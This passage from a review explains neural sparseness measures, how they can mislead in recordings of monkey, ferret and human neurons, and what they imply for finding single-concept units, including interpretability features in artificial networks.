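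The index a would not have revealed that the neurons carried more than five times as much information about faces as about other pictures. Calculated from the full firing rate, a is almost the same for both. With the spontaneous rate subtracted, the neurons look more selective among the other pictures than among the faces, the opposite of what the information measure shows. For example, one neuron raised its firing by an average of 9.6 spikes per second for faces and 1.1 for other pictures, and only one of the other pictures raised it by more than 10. Its a was 0.57 for faces and 0.33 for other pictures, where lower values mean sparser responses. Because a ignores the overall size of the responses, a few weak responses among many near zero can count as sparse, even if the neuron barely distinguishes the pictures.

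Rolls and Tovee also compared their values with those from the hippocampus, where a is around 0.01 to 0.04. They proposed that a distributed code helps a sensory area tell similar faces apart, while a sparse code helps a memory system store many patterns. This explanation connects the 1991 formula to the recordings, but it concerns the function of a brain area and doesn't assign a meaning to any one cell.

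### The rest of the scene

Vinje and Gallant tested the efficient-coding idea in V1 of awake macaques, both during free viewing of natural scenes and under conditions that imitated natural vision. A V1 neuron has a classical receptive field, the small region where a stimulus can drive it, and a surrounding region that modifies its response. When the stimulus also covered the surrounding region, individual neurons became more selective, the population's responses became sparser, and pairs of neurons became much less correlated.

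The conclusion concerned the efficiency of the code in natural vision. The result also shows that S for a single V1 neuron depends on how much of the scene the experimenter shows it, so S is not a fixed property of the neuron.

### Why lifetime sparseness does not determine population sparseness

Early studies did not keep single-neuron and population sparseness separate. The capacity formula concerns patterns across neurons, but Rolls and Tovee calculated the sparseness measure *a* for one neuron at a time, across pictures. Lehky and colleagues write that experimenters and modellers seemed to treat the two kinds as interchangeable, and they credit Ben Willmore and David Tolhurst with pointing out in 2001 why the distinction matters.

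Willmore and Tolhurst compared several biologically inspired schemes for encoding images as the responses of model neurons. They measured each scheme's population sparseness with kurtosis, the Treves–Rolls index and "activity sparseness", which depends on how many neurons are active, and the three measures agreed closely. Lifetime kurtosis did not correlate with population sparseness in these schemes, and they concluded that lifetime kurtosis provides no information about it. They made no claim about what a neuron with high lifetime kurtosis stands for.

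Lifetime and population sparseness can differ, as a hypothetical table of 100 neurons and 100 pictures shows. Suppose each neuron fires at 10 spikes per second to one picture and is silent for the other 99. Its lifetime excess kurtosis is then 95, regardless of which picture it responds to. If every neuron responds to a different picture, each picture activates one neuron, and population excess kurtosis is also 95. If the neurons form ten groups of ten, and each group responds to a different picture, then ten pictures activate ten neurons each, with a population excess kurtosis of 5.1, and the other 90 activate none. If all the neurons respond to the same picture, that picture activates the whole population equally, which is the densest possible response, and the other 99 activate none.

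These cases differ in how much the neurons' responses overlap. Overlap can also make a population look sparse when it isn't, as when the same few neurons respond strongly to every stimulus. In *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates*, Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno call this pseudosparseness. They point out that researchers who measure population sparseness as a sign of efficient coding implicitly assume that each stimulus activates a different random set of neurons. To check this assumption, they examined how strongly population responses to different stimuli were correlated in seven areas of macaque cortex.

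### 674 neurons and 806 photographs

Leonardo Franco and colleagues concluded in 2007 that lifetime and population sparseness were identical in the monkey's inferotemporal cortex (IT), a high-level visual area involved in object recognition. With a much larger data set from the same area, Lehky and colleagues found that the two measures differed. They kept every neuron they could record reliably, whereas Rolls and Tovee chose neurons for their stimulus preferences. They showed each photograph about ten times per neuron, for about a tenth of a second each time.

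Mean excess kurtosis was 3.50 for single neurons across photographs and 12.51 for the population's responses to single photographs. The medians were 1.88 and 9.61. The Vinje–Gallant index was also higher for the population, with a median of 0.56 compared with 0.29 for single neurons. The population values were higher in each monkey separately as well.

Lehky and colleagues then tested why population kurtosis was higher than single-neuron kurtosis. Neurons with higher average firing rates might have caused the difference, so they divided each neuron's responses by its own mean, but population kurtosis remained higher. Removing the 10% of neurons with the highest single-neuron kurtosis barely affected population sparseness. Removing the 10% with the largest dynamic range, meaning those whose firing varied most from picture to picture, reduced it sharply. When they divided each neuron's responses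 by its standard deviation, so that all neurons had the same range, population kurtosis fell below single-neuron kurtosis.

So the high population kurtosis came mainly from differences in response range among neurons. This is the same effect of variation in scale as before, but across neurons instead of inputs. Population kurtosis can therefore be high in IT even if individual neurons are not very selective.

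Lehky and colleagues went further than most by using the upper tails of the response distributions to draw conclusions about what the neurons respond to. They fitted a curve to the strongest 10% of responses and estimated a tail index, which is positive if the tail falls off slowly as a power law, zero if it falls off exponentially, and negative if it stops at a finite maximum. The mean index was −0.43 for single neurons and −0.05 for the population. Subtracting spontaneous firing raised the population value to 0.24.

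A negative index for single neurons means that testing more photographs would be unlikely to produce a much stronger response. In line with this, a neuron's second-best photograph produced on average 89% of the response to its best. Lehky and colleagues inferred that each neuron's "critical feature", the visual feature that drives it best, must be simple enough to appear often in a limited set of pictures. They also inferred from the heavier tails of the population that different neurons are tuned to many different features. They presented this as evidence against theories in which the brain breaks every object into a small set of standard parts.

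This is a general claim about content, namely how complex the features are and how many exist. It does not identify any neuron's feature, and it assumes that each neuron has only one critical feature. If a neuron responded strongly to two unrelated complex features, about twice as many pictures would drive it close to its maximum as would drive a neuron with only one of them, and the tail of its response distribution could look like that of a neuron with a single, simpler feature. Neurons also cannot fire arbitrarily fast, so their responses should have some upper limit whatever they are tuned to.

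### Simulated neurons and artificial networks

Dong, Liu and Hu (2017), in *Comparison of IT Neural Response Statistics with Simulations*, assumed that each neuron responds to only a few stimuli out of a very large number and asked whether population sparseness would then exceed single-neuron selectivity.

In one version, the researchers simulated 10,000 neurons and 2,000 stimuli. For each neuron, they picked a number of effective stimuli, up to a maximum of 100 or 200, and selected those stimuli at random. They gave each neuron a random maximum response and each of its effective stimuli a random response between about 37% and 100% of that maximum. In another version, responses followed gamma distributions, the family of skewed curves that best fitted the single-neuron recordings. They also tried versions with noise and with correlated neurons.

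Population sparseness came out higher than single-neuron sparseness in most cases, and Dong and colleagues regard this as support for the interpretation of the IT data. The support is weaker than it looks, because their simulation shows that selective neurons can produce the observed order, whereas the original argument inferred simple features of many kinds from that order. In the first version of the simulation, the program chose each neuron's stimuli at random, so those stimuli need not share any visual feature. The same order can therefore arise in a population with no features at all.

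Dong and colleagues also report problems with the statistics. Kurtosis and the tail index sometimes varied widely, and in the gamma version the estimates depended heavily on how the researchers chose the parameters for different neurons.

In artificial networks trained to classify photographs, the order is reversed. Tripp (2016), in *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex*, showed approximately the same 806 pictures to the convolutional networks AlexNet and VGG-16. He took 674 units from each of the last three layers of each network, to match the number of recorded neurons. Population sparseness was similar to that in IT, but single-unit selectivity was higher than population sparseness in all six layers. A minority of units, which were active only very rarely, accounted for a disproportionate part of the networks' sparseness, and the rest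 were less sparse than average.

Tripp's selection of units could explain part of the reversal. He took those with the highest peak activations, which may favour units with rare, extreme responses, whereas the IT sample included every stable cell. He used the comparison to judge how closely the networks resemble IT and drew no conclusions from it about the features the units detect.

His results still bear on that question. Training ties each unit in the last layer to an object category, but units in the two layers before it have no assigned category. The same order appeared in all three layers of both networks, so it does not distinguish units with a known single meaning from units without one.

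### From V1 to inferotemporal cortex

In macaques viewing natural images, lifetime sparseness does not increase from V1 to V2 to V4, which makes it unlikely that the visual system simply maximises it. An increase might be expected from the popular account that neurons become more selective for particular objects along the pathway from V1 through V2 and V4 to IT.

A high lifetime kurtosis or S also does not mean that a neuron fires little. If a neuron fired ten times as many spikes to every picture, both statistics would stay the same, although the neuron would use far more energy. Responses in all three areas roughly follow exponential distributions. Among distributions of non-negative rates with a given mean, the exponential has the highest entropy, so this result fits the idea that neurons transmit as much information as they can with limited energy. That idea explains the shape of the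 distribution without reference to what the neurons detect.

The comparison between V4 and IT is more revealing because it combines sparseness with tests of what the neurons respond to. In *Balanced Increases in Selectivity and Tolerance Produce Constant Sparseness*, DiCarlo and Rust (2012) found that IT neurons were more selective than V4 neurons for conjunctions (particular combinations of visual features) and more tolerant, meaning that they kept responding when those features moved or changed size. Yet the two areas had closely matched sparseness for natural images. In both, the average neuron gave more than half of its peak response to about 10% of the images.

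The two changes can cancel, as a hypothetical example shows. A V4 neuron responds to a curve in one position, and 10% of images contain a curve there. An IT neuron responds only to a curve that meets a corner, which occurs at any given position in only 1% of images, but it responds to this combination at any of ten positions. If the combination never occurs twice in an image, the IT neuron also responds to 10% of images. Treated as on/off units, both neurons have an excess kurtosis of 5.1 and an S of 0.90, even though the IT neuron detects a more complex feature and does so at more positions.

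DiCarlo and Rust found that, within each area, sparser neurons tended to be more selective for conjunctions, so sparseness carried some information about content. But sparser neurons also tended to be less tolerant. A neuron that responds to a face from only one angle is sparser than one that responds to it from every angle, but the second seems closer to representing the person. Choosing the sparsest neurons could therefore favour detectors of particular views over detectors of the thing itself.

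### Sparseness during development and learning

*No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex*, by Berkes, White and Fiser, reports that V1 activity in ferrets watching natural movies became less sparse as the animals matured. This appeared to contradict the theory that the visual cortex learns a sparse code from experience, since such learning might be expected to make activity sparser with age.

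Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013), in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, showed that the contradiction is only apparent. Their model, SAILnet, is a network of spiking neurons that inhibit one another and adjust their firing thresholds to maintain a target average rate. They gave its 250 neurons random receptive fields and trained it on natural images. To imitate the ferret recordings, which picked up several cells at once, they summed the activity of random groups of eight neurons. They then tracked activity, population and lifetime sparseness, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

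All three measures fell during training when the network began with high thresholds and strong inhibition, and rose when it began with lower thresholds and weaker inhibition. The two networks ended with very similar sparseness and similar receptive fields, which agreed well with those of simple cells recorded in macaques. Settings such as the target firing rate determined the final sparseness, and the direction of change depended on whether the network started above or below its final sparseness. Results for single neurons were qualitatively similar, but the changes were smaller.

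Zylberberg and DeWeese obtained both directions of change in Olshausen and Field's model too, by altering only the size of the initial random patterns. The model minimises the error in rebuilding the image plus a penalty on the strengths. If the patterns start out faint, rebuilding an image takes large strengths, and the penalty switches off units that improve the result only slightly, so activity is very sparse. As the patterns grow during training, smaller strengths are enough, more units stay on and sparseness falls.

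Zylberberg and DeWeese concluded only that falling sparseness in young ferrets does not rule out sparse coding as a principle. Their evidence that the trained model neurons had learned meaningful features was the shapes of the receptive fields. In the runs where sparseness fell, the neurons had higher sparseness scores at the start, when their receptive fields were random noise, than after they had learned to detect edges.

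## How the indices mislead in neural recordings

A neuron's measured sparseness depends both on what the neuron responds to and on how the experimenter recorded it. Berkes and colleagues consider the direct evidence for sparse coding inconclusive, mostly because researchers have no reference values for judging the sparseness they measure. Most of the known distortions can be corrected, but the corrected value may be no better as evidence of what the neuron represents.

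### Firing rates cannot be negative

Kurtosis suits the output of a linear filter, which can be positive or negative and often spreads symmetrically around zero. The mean then corresponds to no response, and both tails contain strong responses. A neuron's firing rate cannot be negative, so its distribution usually has only one long tail. Kurtosis measures deviations from the mean, which for a neuron is above zero. It is also defined to be zero for a Gaussian, but firing rates cannot be exactly Gaussian because a Gaussian includes negative values.

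The floor itself pushes kurtosis up. Let δ be the standard deviation of a neuron's responses divided by their mean. Meer and Weeks (2024), in *Bounded distributions place limits on skewness and larger moments*, show that the skewness of strictly positive numbers must exceed δ − 1/δ. (Skewness is the third standardised moment, which is positive when the long tail is on the right.) Before 3 is subtracted, kurtosis is always at least 1 plus the square of the skewness, and the Treves–Rolls index a equals 1/(1 + δ²). Combining these facts gives, for any neuron with a below 0.5,

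excess kurtosis ≥ 1/(a(1 − a)) − 6

The right-hand side is the excess kurtosis of an on/off unit that is on for a share a of inputs. A neuron with a = 0.1 therefore has an excess kurtosis of at least 5.1, whatever the shape of its response distribution. When spike data have high kurtosis, part of it comes from a mean that is small compared with the standard deviation.

The Treves–Rolls and Vinje–Gallant indices measure responses from zero, which for a neuron means silence, rather than comparing them with a Gaussian. They also have fixed limits. Both properties make them easier to interpret than kurtosis as measures of uneven firing. But the Treves–Rolls index a depends only on δ, so, like kurtosis, it cannot show which inputs drive the neuron.

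### Too few stimuli

Cox (2010), in *Speaking Stata*, reviews a limit on kurtosis that statisticians have repeatedly rediscovered. For n values, kurtosis before subtracting 3 cannot exceed

n − 2 + 1/(n − 1)

A sample reaches this limit when all its values but one are equal. With the 68 pictures Rolls and Tovee used, the limit is about 66, or 63 for excess kurtosis. A perfect on/off detector of something that appears in 0.1% of natural scenes has a true excess kurtosis of 995, so an experiment of that size could never measure it. If the experimenter chose 68 scenes at random, there would also be a 93% chance that none contained the preferred stimulus. The neuron would then look silent, and researchers can easily miss silent neurons. Lehky and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure would have missed any cell that had no spontaneous activity and did not respond to the pictures shown as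 the electrode advanced.

Small samples also underestimate kurtosis even when the values are not near the limit. Cox drew 10,000 samples of 50 numbers from a lognormal distribution with a true kurtosis of 113.9 (without subtracting 3). The average sample kurtosis was 11.8 and the highest was 46.9. Distributions with infinite variance have no true kurtosis, and their expected sample kurtosis grows in proportion to the sample size.

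Kurtosis depends on sample size, which makes experiments hard to compare. When Lehky and colleagues recalculated it from random subsets of their data, lifetime kurtosis rose with the number of pictures, and population kurtosis rose faster with the number of neurons. They suggest this is why Franco and colleagues found no difference between lifetime and population sparseness in a sample of 44 neurons and 20 pictures. With 20 pictures, a neuron's excess kurtosis cannot exceed about 15.

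Researchers can compare data sets of equal size, as Lehky and colleagues did with IT and V1. Cox recommends simulating samples from plausible distributions, and mentions summaries based on quantiles or L-moments (weighted averages of the ordered values) as alternatives. Rimoldini (2013), in *Weighted skewness and kurtosis unbiased by sample size*, corrects the estimators, and notes that more robust measures are steadier but can miss characteristic features of the data. These methods improve the estimates, but they can't determine how a neuron would have responded to stimuli that the experimenter never showed.

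The Vinje–Gallant index corrects for the number of pictures shown, so a neuron that responds to just one picture scores 1 in any experiment. This puts experiments on a common scale, but the score no longer shows how rare the response is. A neuron that responds to only one of 20 pictures gets the same score as a neuron that responds to only one of 806.

### The choice of stimuli

Adding stimuli doesn't make the indices more reliable if they are the wrong stimuli. A hypothetical neuron that responds equally to every face and to nothing else detects the same concept whatever pictures it is tested on, but its scores change with the proportion of faces. With 23 faces and 45 other pictures, its excess kurtosis is −1.5 and its S is 0.67. With 23 faces and 977 other pictures, the values are 38.5 and 0.98. If all the pictures are faces, S is zero and kurtosis is undefined.

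Lehky and colleagues tested how much the choice of pictures affects kurtosis in real data. For each neuron, they randomly selected 100 responses to the quarter of the pictures that drove it most strongly, and added them to the original 806 responses as if they came from new pictures. Mean single-neuron kurtosis fell from 3.50 to 2.47. Adding 100 responses from the least effective quarter instead raised it only to 3.65. They called these effects modest, but in the first test, 12% more pictures lowered mean kurtosis by 29%.

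The size of the pictures and the animal's behaviour also affect the result. *Latency shortening with enhanced sparseness and responsiveness in V1* reports higher lifetime sparseness than the averages of 0.49 and 0.41 that another group measured in two monkeys, and attributes part of the difference to its larger stimuli. It also found that V1 cells responded more sparsely when a monkey moved its eyes around a scene than when the scene suddenly appeared.

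The usual remedy is to test neurons with natural images, so that sparseness describes how often a neuron responds in conditions like those the animal lives in. This requires a representative sample of natural images, and Lehky and colleagues point out that nobody can design one for inferotemporal (IT) cortex without knowing which image features matter to its neurons. Even with a perfect sample, the score would still depend on how often the concept appears.

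### Time windows and spike noise

A neuron's spike count varies even when the stimulus stays the same. Suppose a neuron ignores the stimulus completely and fires at random at an average of 10 spikes per second. If its spikes follow a Poisson process, in which each spike is independent of the others, the variance of the count equals its mean, m. The mean of the squared counts is then m + m², so

a = m² / (m + m²) = m / (1 + m)

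The excess kurtosis of the counts is 1/m. Both statistics depend on the length of the window in which the experimenter counts spikes.

| Counting window | Mean spikes, m | a | S (many windows) | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ms | 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 5.0 |
| 50 ms | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 2.0 |
| 200 ms | 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 800 ms | 8 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.1 |

A neuron that carries no information about the stimulus looks highly selective when its spikes are counted in 20-millisecond windows. Such a short window rarely contains more than one spike, so nearly every count is 0 or 1. Rolls, Treves and colleagues (1997) found in *Information in the Neuronal Representation of Individual Stimuli* that face-responsive neurons effectively act as binary variables in windows of this length.

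Averaging over repeated presentations reduces the problem. If the experimenter shows each picture ten times and averages the counts, the variance due to noise falls to a tenth. In the 50-millisecond example, a rises from 0.33 to 0.83, much closer to the 1 that an unselective neuron should have.

Tolhurst, Smyth and Thompson (2009), in *The Sparseness of Neuronal Responses in Ferret Primary Visual Cortex*, examined how such noise affects measurements of real neurons. They recorded 89 V1 neurons in anaesthetised ferrets while flashing natural scenes. Twelve neurons (13%) responded to fewer than 5% of the images, but half responded to more than 25%. The median firing rate was 4.1 spikes per second, slightly higher than they predicted from the energy that firing uses.

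Tolhurst and colleagues repeated images and found that variation in the responses to the same image had exaggerated the sparseness measures. Spike timing was not reliable enough to make up for the noisy spike counts. The delay before a neuron's first spike varied more between repeats of one image than between different images. They concluded that the responses did not seem compatible with a sparse code in which neurons fire rarely but reliably.

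The researchers also recorded each neuron's responses to moving gratings, which are patterns of parallel light and dark bars. Differences in how the neurons responded to gratings accounted for 67% of the variance in their sparseness values. Much of the difference in sparseness between neurons therefore came from their tuning to these simple patterns, which researchers can measure without showing any natural scenes.

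*Animation of natural scene by virtual eye-movements evokes high precision* calls the ferret case debatable because Tolhurst and colleagues flashed their scenes instead of animating them. The same paper and earlier work in cats and monkeys found that responses became sparser when natural scenes filled the visual field. Experiments with flashed scenes may therefore underestimate how sparsely the ferret's cortex responds in normal vision, but noise would still affect the measurements.

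Lehky and colleagues, by contrast, found that adding Poisson noise to a model of IT had very little effect on kurtosis. The two results may be compatible, because noise affects the statistics to different degrees. Suppose a neuron's true responses to different images follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one spike per window, so that a is 0.5 and excess kurtosis is 6. Poisson noise lowers a by a third, to 0.33, but raises excess kurtosis only to 6.5.

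Tolhurst (2006), in *Is the code in ferret V1 a 'sparse code'?*, described another correction, for the greater variability of strong responses in V1. This variability makes the difference between 50 and 60 spikes harder to detect than the difference between 0 and 10. He replotted the responses on a scale where each step is equally easy to distinguish, which made the distributions much less kurtotic. If the variance is proportional to the mean, this amounts to taking the square root of each response. For exponentially distributed responses, the square root lowers excess kurtosis from 6 to about 0.25. It doesn't change the kurtosis of an on/off neuron's responses, because they still take only two values.

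Presenting each image repeatedly can improve the interpretation of a sparseness index as well as its estimate, because it shows whether a neuron responds to the same images each time. A neuron that does not can hardly stand for anything in those images. But reliable responses do not show that a neuron stands for one concept, since it could respond reliably to both a lighthouse and a tractor.

### Baselines and thresholds

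A neuron's spontaneous firing lowers S but not kurtosis. Rolls and Tovee correct for this by counting responses below the spontaneous rate as zero, which keeps the index *a* usable but discards the decreases in firing.

Decreases in firing can be important. Of the 659 IT neurons for which Lehky and colleagues had the spontaneous rate, 78 produced large decreases in firing more often than large increases. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes neurons in the visual cortex that use both a preferred feature, which raises their firing, and an "anti-preferred" feature, which lowers it. On this account, a weak response is as much a part of the code as a strong one.

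Suppose such a neuron normally fires at 20 spikes per second, rises to 40 for one feature and falls to zero for another, and each feature appears in 5% of images. The excess kurtosis of its responses is 7. Subtracting the baseline and setting negative values to zero removes the response to the second feature. The neuron then appears to respond to only 5% of images, with an excess kurtosis of 15 and an S of 0.95, so it looks more selective than it is.

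The fraction of images that a neuron responds to depends on the threshold for counting a response. If a neuron's firing rates across images follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 spikes per second, the rate exceeds 10 for 37% of images, 20 for 14% and 30 for 5%. An experimenter could truthfully report that this neuron responds to about a third of the images or to a twentieth.

A threshold set at half the neuron's maximum response depends on the number of images, because the largest response in a sample tends to grow as images are added. For the same neuron, the expected maximum is about 48 spikes per second with 68 images and 73 with 806, so the share of responses above half the maximum falls from about 9% to 2.6%, although the neuron has not changed. Reporting the fraction at several fixed thresholds would show how it depends on the threshold, but not which threshold separates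 meaningful responses from the rest.

### Heavy tails from ordinary inputs

Even an accurately measured heavy tail can have an uninteresting explanation. Treves, Panzeri and colleagues (1999), in *Firing Rate Distributions and Efficiency of Information Transmission of Inferior Temporal Cortex*, tested the proposal that neurons use an exponential distribution of spike counts because it is efficient. They recorded 15 face-selective neurons while two macaques watched a five-minute video of familiar laboratory scenes, with a face in view about 30% of the time. They recorded some neurons during more than one showing, which gave 22 data sets. They counted spikes in windows of five lengths, from 50 to 800 milliseconds, giving 110 distributions.

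Their alternative did not assume that firing rates serve a goal such as efficiency. A neuron sums electrical currents from many other cells, and if those inputs are only weakly correlated, the central limit theorem makes the total roughly Gaussian. The neuron fires only when the total exceeds a threshold, so any total below it produces a firing rate of zero. In the "S+F" model, the total has slow fluctuations, which may reflect changes in the scene, and fast ones within the counting window, which may reflect noise. The fast fluctuations sometimes push a total that is just below the threshold above it. Averaging over the window therefore turns the sharp threshold into a gradual curve, which stretches the Gaussian tail closer to an exponential one.

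| Model | Share of 110 distributions that rejected it (p < 0.01) |
|---|---|
| Poisson | 100% |
| Gaussian cut off at a threshold, slow fluctuations only | 96.3% |
| Exponential | 83.6% |
| S+F | 15.4% |

The S+F model had 11 adjustable parameters per data set and the exponential model had one, though the statistical test made some allowance for this difference. Results were similar for 14 neurons in another monkey that viewed 65 still pictures. The test rejected the exponential model in 75% of those cases and S+F in 1.8%. Treves and colleagues concluded that the distributions are consistent with no special principle or purpose behind their shape, and that spike-count histograms provide no evidence for one.

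Thresholding weakens the argument that mixing many features must lower kurtosis, because that argument applies to the sum before any threshold. Suppose a unit adds up so many unrelated features that its total input is Gaussian, with an excess kurtosis of zero. If the unit outputs only the part of the total that exceeds the mean, the output's excess kurtosis is about 2.4. If the threshold is one standard deviation above the mean, the excess kurtosis is about 20 and S is about 0.91. A unit can therefore have a sparse, heavy-tailed output while responding to a mixture of thousands of features.

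The result from Treves and colleagues shows that a neuron's firing-rate distribution is a poor guide to meaning. It doesn't show that neurons with such distributions are meaningless, since the ones they recorded did prefer faces. The model assumes that a neuron's inputs are unrelated to its connection strengths, but learning would make them related. Treves and colleagues cite calculations in which such learning changed the distribution only slightly. If those calculations are right, a neuron that had learned to detect something could have nearly the same distribution as one that had not.

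In 1996, Roland Baddeley found another ordinary source of heavy tails in the images themselves. Some parts of a natural image, such as sky, have little contrast, and others, such as foliage, have a lot. A filter whose weights add up to zero doesn't respond to overall brightness, so its outputs are small in low-contrast regions and large, either positive or negative, in high-contrast ones. This produces heavy tails in the same way as variation in the norm of activation vectors. Baddeley argued that the variation in local contrast was enough to predict the kurtosis of such filters' outputs well, and that a filter can have highly kurtotic outputs without having found any interesting structure in the image.

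He also found that, of the filters he tested, the difference between two neighbouring pixels had the highest kurtosis and the lowest signal-to-noise ratio. Among filters with a bright centre and a dark surround, or the reverse, kurtosis was highest at the smallest possible size, which does not match real neurons. His results imply that a search for sparse responses needs other constraints to find realistic receptive fields, though they do not rule out sparse coding in the brain. Olshausen and Field's model has such a constraint, since its patterns must also rebuild the image.

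Dividing each output by the local contrast would remove much of this effect, and neurons do something similar when they adjust their sensitivity to the strength of the input. Iyer and Burge (2019) model responses to natural images using a receptive field, this kind of normalisation, and noise, and report that all three shape the distribution of responses. A kurtosis that stays high after normalisation is better evidence that the filter matches some structure in images, though that structure could still be an edge that occurs in faces, fences and furniture.

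### Which problems disappear in artificial networks

An artificial network gives the same activation every time it receives the same input, so there is no spike noise and no need for repeated presentations. Researchers can also record millions of responses. With a million inputs, the upper limit on kurtosis is almost a million, so the limit rarely matters in practice. Estimates can still be unstable if a few very large activations dominate the tail, and a million tokens may contain no example of a very rare concept.

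Researchers studying language models avoid having to choose a time window only if they treat each token as a separate input. Suppose a feature fires on a random 1% of tokens, and a researcher records its highest activation in each 500-token document. The feature fires at least once in over 99% of documents, so it looks dense across documents even though it is sparse across tokens. A neuron's measured sparseness similarly changes with the length of the window used to count its spikes.

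The choice of inputs matters as much for learned features as for neurons, and thresholds are still arbitrary. SAE features have a natural baseline of zero, but a direction in activation space can have a large average value and respond positively or negatively. Setting its negative values to zero could therefore hide a second feature, as it can in a neuron.

Heavy tails can also still come from ordinary sources such as thresholding. Many artificial neurons output zero whenever their total input is below a threshold, the same operation that raised the kurtosis of a Gaussian mixture from 0 to 20. Recording more activations from such a neuron would make the kurtosis estimate more precise but would not remove the threshold's effect on it.

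## Human neurons that respond to one person

*Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) describes the closest biological parallel to a monosemantic feature: cells that responded to pictures of one person and to almost nothing else the patient saw. The cells were in the medial temporal lobe (MTL), a region deep in the brain that includes the hippocampus and is central to forming memories. Eight patients with severe epilepsy had electrodes there so that doctors could find where their seizures began, and the researchers recorded from the cells while the patients looked at pictures.

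### Screening and testing

In a screening session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, including some that the researchers chose after interviewing the patient. The researchers then identified the pictures that at least one unit had responded to. In a later testing session, they showed three to eight different views of each person or thing in those pictures.

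A unit counted as responding to a picture if its spike count exceeded its resting average by five standard deviations and included at least two spikes. Of 993 units, some of which combined spikes from several cells, 132 responded to at least one picture in the testing sessions. On average, those 132 units responded to 2.8% of the pictures.

Screening covers many unrelated things, so it measures how rarely a unit responds. Testing covers far fewer, 14 on average, but shows each in several forms. This can reveal whether a unit responds to a person or only to something in one photograph of that person.

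The best-known unit, in one patient's left hippocampus, responded to all seven photographs that showed the actress Jennifer Aniston alone. It gave no significant response to the other 80 pictures, some of which showed her with the actor Brad Pitt. If the unit is treated as either on or off, its excess kurtosis would be about 89 in a screening session with one picture of Aniston among 94, and about 7.5 in the testing session, with seven among 87. Kurtosis falls by more than 90%, even though the testing session provides much better evidence that the unit responds to a person.

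Quian Quiroga and colleagues measured that evidence with the area under a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. This area is the probability that the unit responds more strongly to a randomly chosen picture of the person than to a randomly chosen picture of anything else, with ties counted as half. The Aniston unit had an area of 1. A unit that responded to seven unrelated pictures, only one of them of Aniston, would have the same excess kurtosis as the Aniston unit, 7.5, but an area of about 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

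The researchers also calculated the area for 99 randomly chosen sets of pictures and required the true set to have a larger area than all of them. Of the 132 responsive units, 51 passed, 38 of them for particular people and the rest for landmarks, animals or foods. Eight of the 51 responded to two different people, or to a person and an object, so a unit could pass without being limited to one concept.

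Responses to names are harder to explain by appearance. One unit responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and her written name, but not to other pictures of Catwoman. Eight of the 132 units responded to both a person and that person's written name. *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes a description of a unit from later experiments that also used spoken names. The unit responded to three pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name, and more weakly to the actress Whoopi Goldberg. A photograph, a written name and a spoken name have no obvious sensory feature in common, so these responses are strong evidence that the units' activity depended on who the person was.

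The concept a unit responds to can also depend on what the patient believes. One unit responded to pictures of both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple. The patient had identified both buildings as the Sydney Opera House, and the unit also responded to the words "Sydney Opera", so the researchers counted the two buildings as one landmark.

### The Aniston cell and her co-star

The day after they found the Aniston cell, the researchers tested it with many more pictures related to her, and it also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the sitcom *Friends*. Quian Quiroga, Itzhak Fried and Christof Koch describe this and similar cases in *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept* (Scientific American, 2013). A neuron that responded to Luke Skywalker also responded to Yoda, another Jedi from *Star Wars*, and a different neuron responded to Quian Quiroga and other researchers who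 had worked with the patient.

The earlier tests used new pictures of Aniston, so they could show that the cell responded to her in many forms, but not whether it responded only to her. Testing that also requires pictures of related people.

Quian Quiroga, Fried and Koch point out that someone could still call the Aniston cell a single-concept neuron by widening the concept to the two blonde women from *Friends*. They prefer the term "concept cells" to "grandmother cells", and observe that when such a cell responds to more than one concept, the concepts tend to be closely related. Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, suggest that the cell might instead encode the memory of an episode that Aniston appeared in, which a picture of either actress could bring to mind. The cell would then stand for one thing, the remembered episode, rather than for Aniston herself.

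### Estimating responses to things nobody showed

A neuron that responds to one of 100 things shown to a person could also respond to many things the researchers did not show. If the person recognises 10,000 things and the neuron responds to 1% of them, it responds to 100.

Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, estimated the true response fraction from 1,425 units recorded in 34 sessions. They started by treating every fraction from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then used Bayes' rule to update that assumption from the responses. For a single cell that responds to s of S pictures, the probability density of its response fraction α becomes proportional to

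αˢ(1 − α)ˢ′, where s′ = S − s

If a cell responds to one of 100 pictures, the most likely value of its response fraction α is 1%, but there is a 95% probability that α is below about 4.6%. One cell's responses therefore give only a rough estimate of α, so Waydo and colleagues extended the method to all the cells in a session, including those that did not respond.

With the five-standard-deviation threshold, their average estimate was 0.54%. Lowering the threshold to three standard deviations raised the estimate to 1.2%, and they concluded that the true value most likely lay between 0.2% and 1%. They assumed that an adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 objects. At 0.54%, each cell would respond to roughly 50 to 150 of those objects, and a typical picture would activate about 5 million of the region's roughly one billion neurons.

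Waydo and colleagues treated their estimate as an upper bound, mainly because electrodes miss neurons that stay silent throughout a session and because the pictures showed things the patients knew well. They also considered an interpretation more favorable to single-concept cells, in which the neurons signal which items are recent or familiar. The relevant total might then be a few hundred items that the memory system is currently tracking, and each neuron might respond to only one or a few of them.

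Waydo and colleagues' method assumes that all cells respond to the same fraction of pictures. For a typical session, it predicted that about 16 units would respond to about 18 pictures in all. On average, they found about eight units responding to about 16 pictures. They considered this a very good match, since sessions varied in size. But one would also expect half as many cells to respond to nearly as many pictures if a few cells respond much more readily than the rest.

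### The dispute over grandmother cells

In 2009 the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued that grandmother cells deserved more serious consideration. His *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells* explains that the theory covers only familiar categories, such as a well-known person, object or word. Under the theory, a cell for one category may respond weakly to similar things, but the brain identifies the category only when the cell fires above some threshold. Zimmer (2009) reports that Bowers found it striking that researchers could locate a neuron that responded to only one face in a hundred. Bowers argued that if the brain recognised faces through large networks of shared neurons, each neuron should respond to most or all of the faces.

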